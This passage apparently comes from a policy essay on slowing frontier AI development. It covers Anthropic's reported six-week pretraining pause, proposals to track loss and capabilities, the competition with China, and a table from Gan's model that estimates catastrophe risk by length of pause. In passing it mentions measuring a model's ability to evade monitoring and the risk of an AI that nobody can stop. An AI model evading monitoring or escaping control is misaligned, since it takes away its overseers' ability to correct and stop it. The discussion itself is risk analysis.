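Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal, and Pachocki had already called for "other measurements" besides perplexity. Larsen and colleagues similarly think perplexity limits would help but would be less useful than other ways of pacing development. The two companies seem to disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about whether to measure it.

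### Rivals abroad

The main objection to any long slowdown is that someone else will build the dangerous model first. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build such a model first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

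The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lead if the rival develops more slowly than the leader did. Gan uses the full year as the length of the delay. If only four months of delay were safe, the 30 months would shrink to 22, and safety research would need to be at least 78% as productive as assumed, instead of 57%.

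This objection limits how long a country can slow down alone, but doesn't rule out a shorter slowdown. A country can also protect its lead by stopping rivals from stealing model weights and by controlling exports of advanced chips, which Amodei supports. Spending six weeks securing weights might even preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. If making the risk very small takes many years, a lead of a few months will not be enough, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but writes as though the right choices at home could make the risks very small. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and Gan found that nobody knows this.

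### Whether the steps are far too small

Other critics think Anthropic's measures barely count as a slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would delay that AI by 84 days, on the generous assumption that no research happens during the waits. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even 60–90 days inadequate, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report.

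Gan's formulas give a rough idea of what short pauses could achieve. The table assumes that every company pauses capability research at the start of the period and moves the freed computing power to safety research.

| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 14 days | 72% |
| Six weeks | 66% |
| Three months | 55% |
| Six months | 37% |
| Twelve months | 15% |

Even in this favourable case, a two-week delay makes little difference. A six-week delay lowers the risk by nine percentage points, a worthwhile reduction, but Anthropic's delay doesn't meet the assumptions behind that figure because its smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't agreed to stop. However, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and in Gan's model, lasting help for safety research can matter more than a few weeks' delay.

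Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to halt, Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Both claims are too strong. A leading company that stops releasing stronger models probably slows its followers a little, since they learn from it, but it can't make them stop. Whether stopping alone is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger it would remove, and neither side has a good estimate of that.

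Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, extra time spent meeting that standard won't help much. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he gives no capability threshold or test, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to having to stop.
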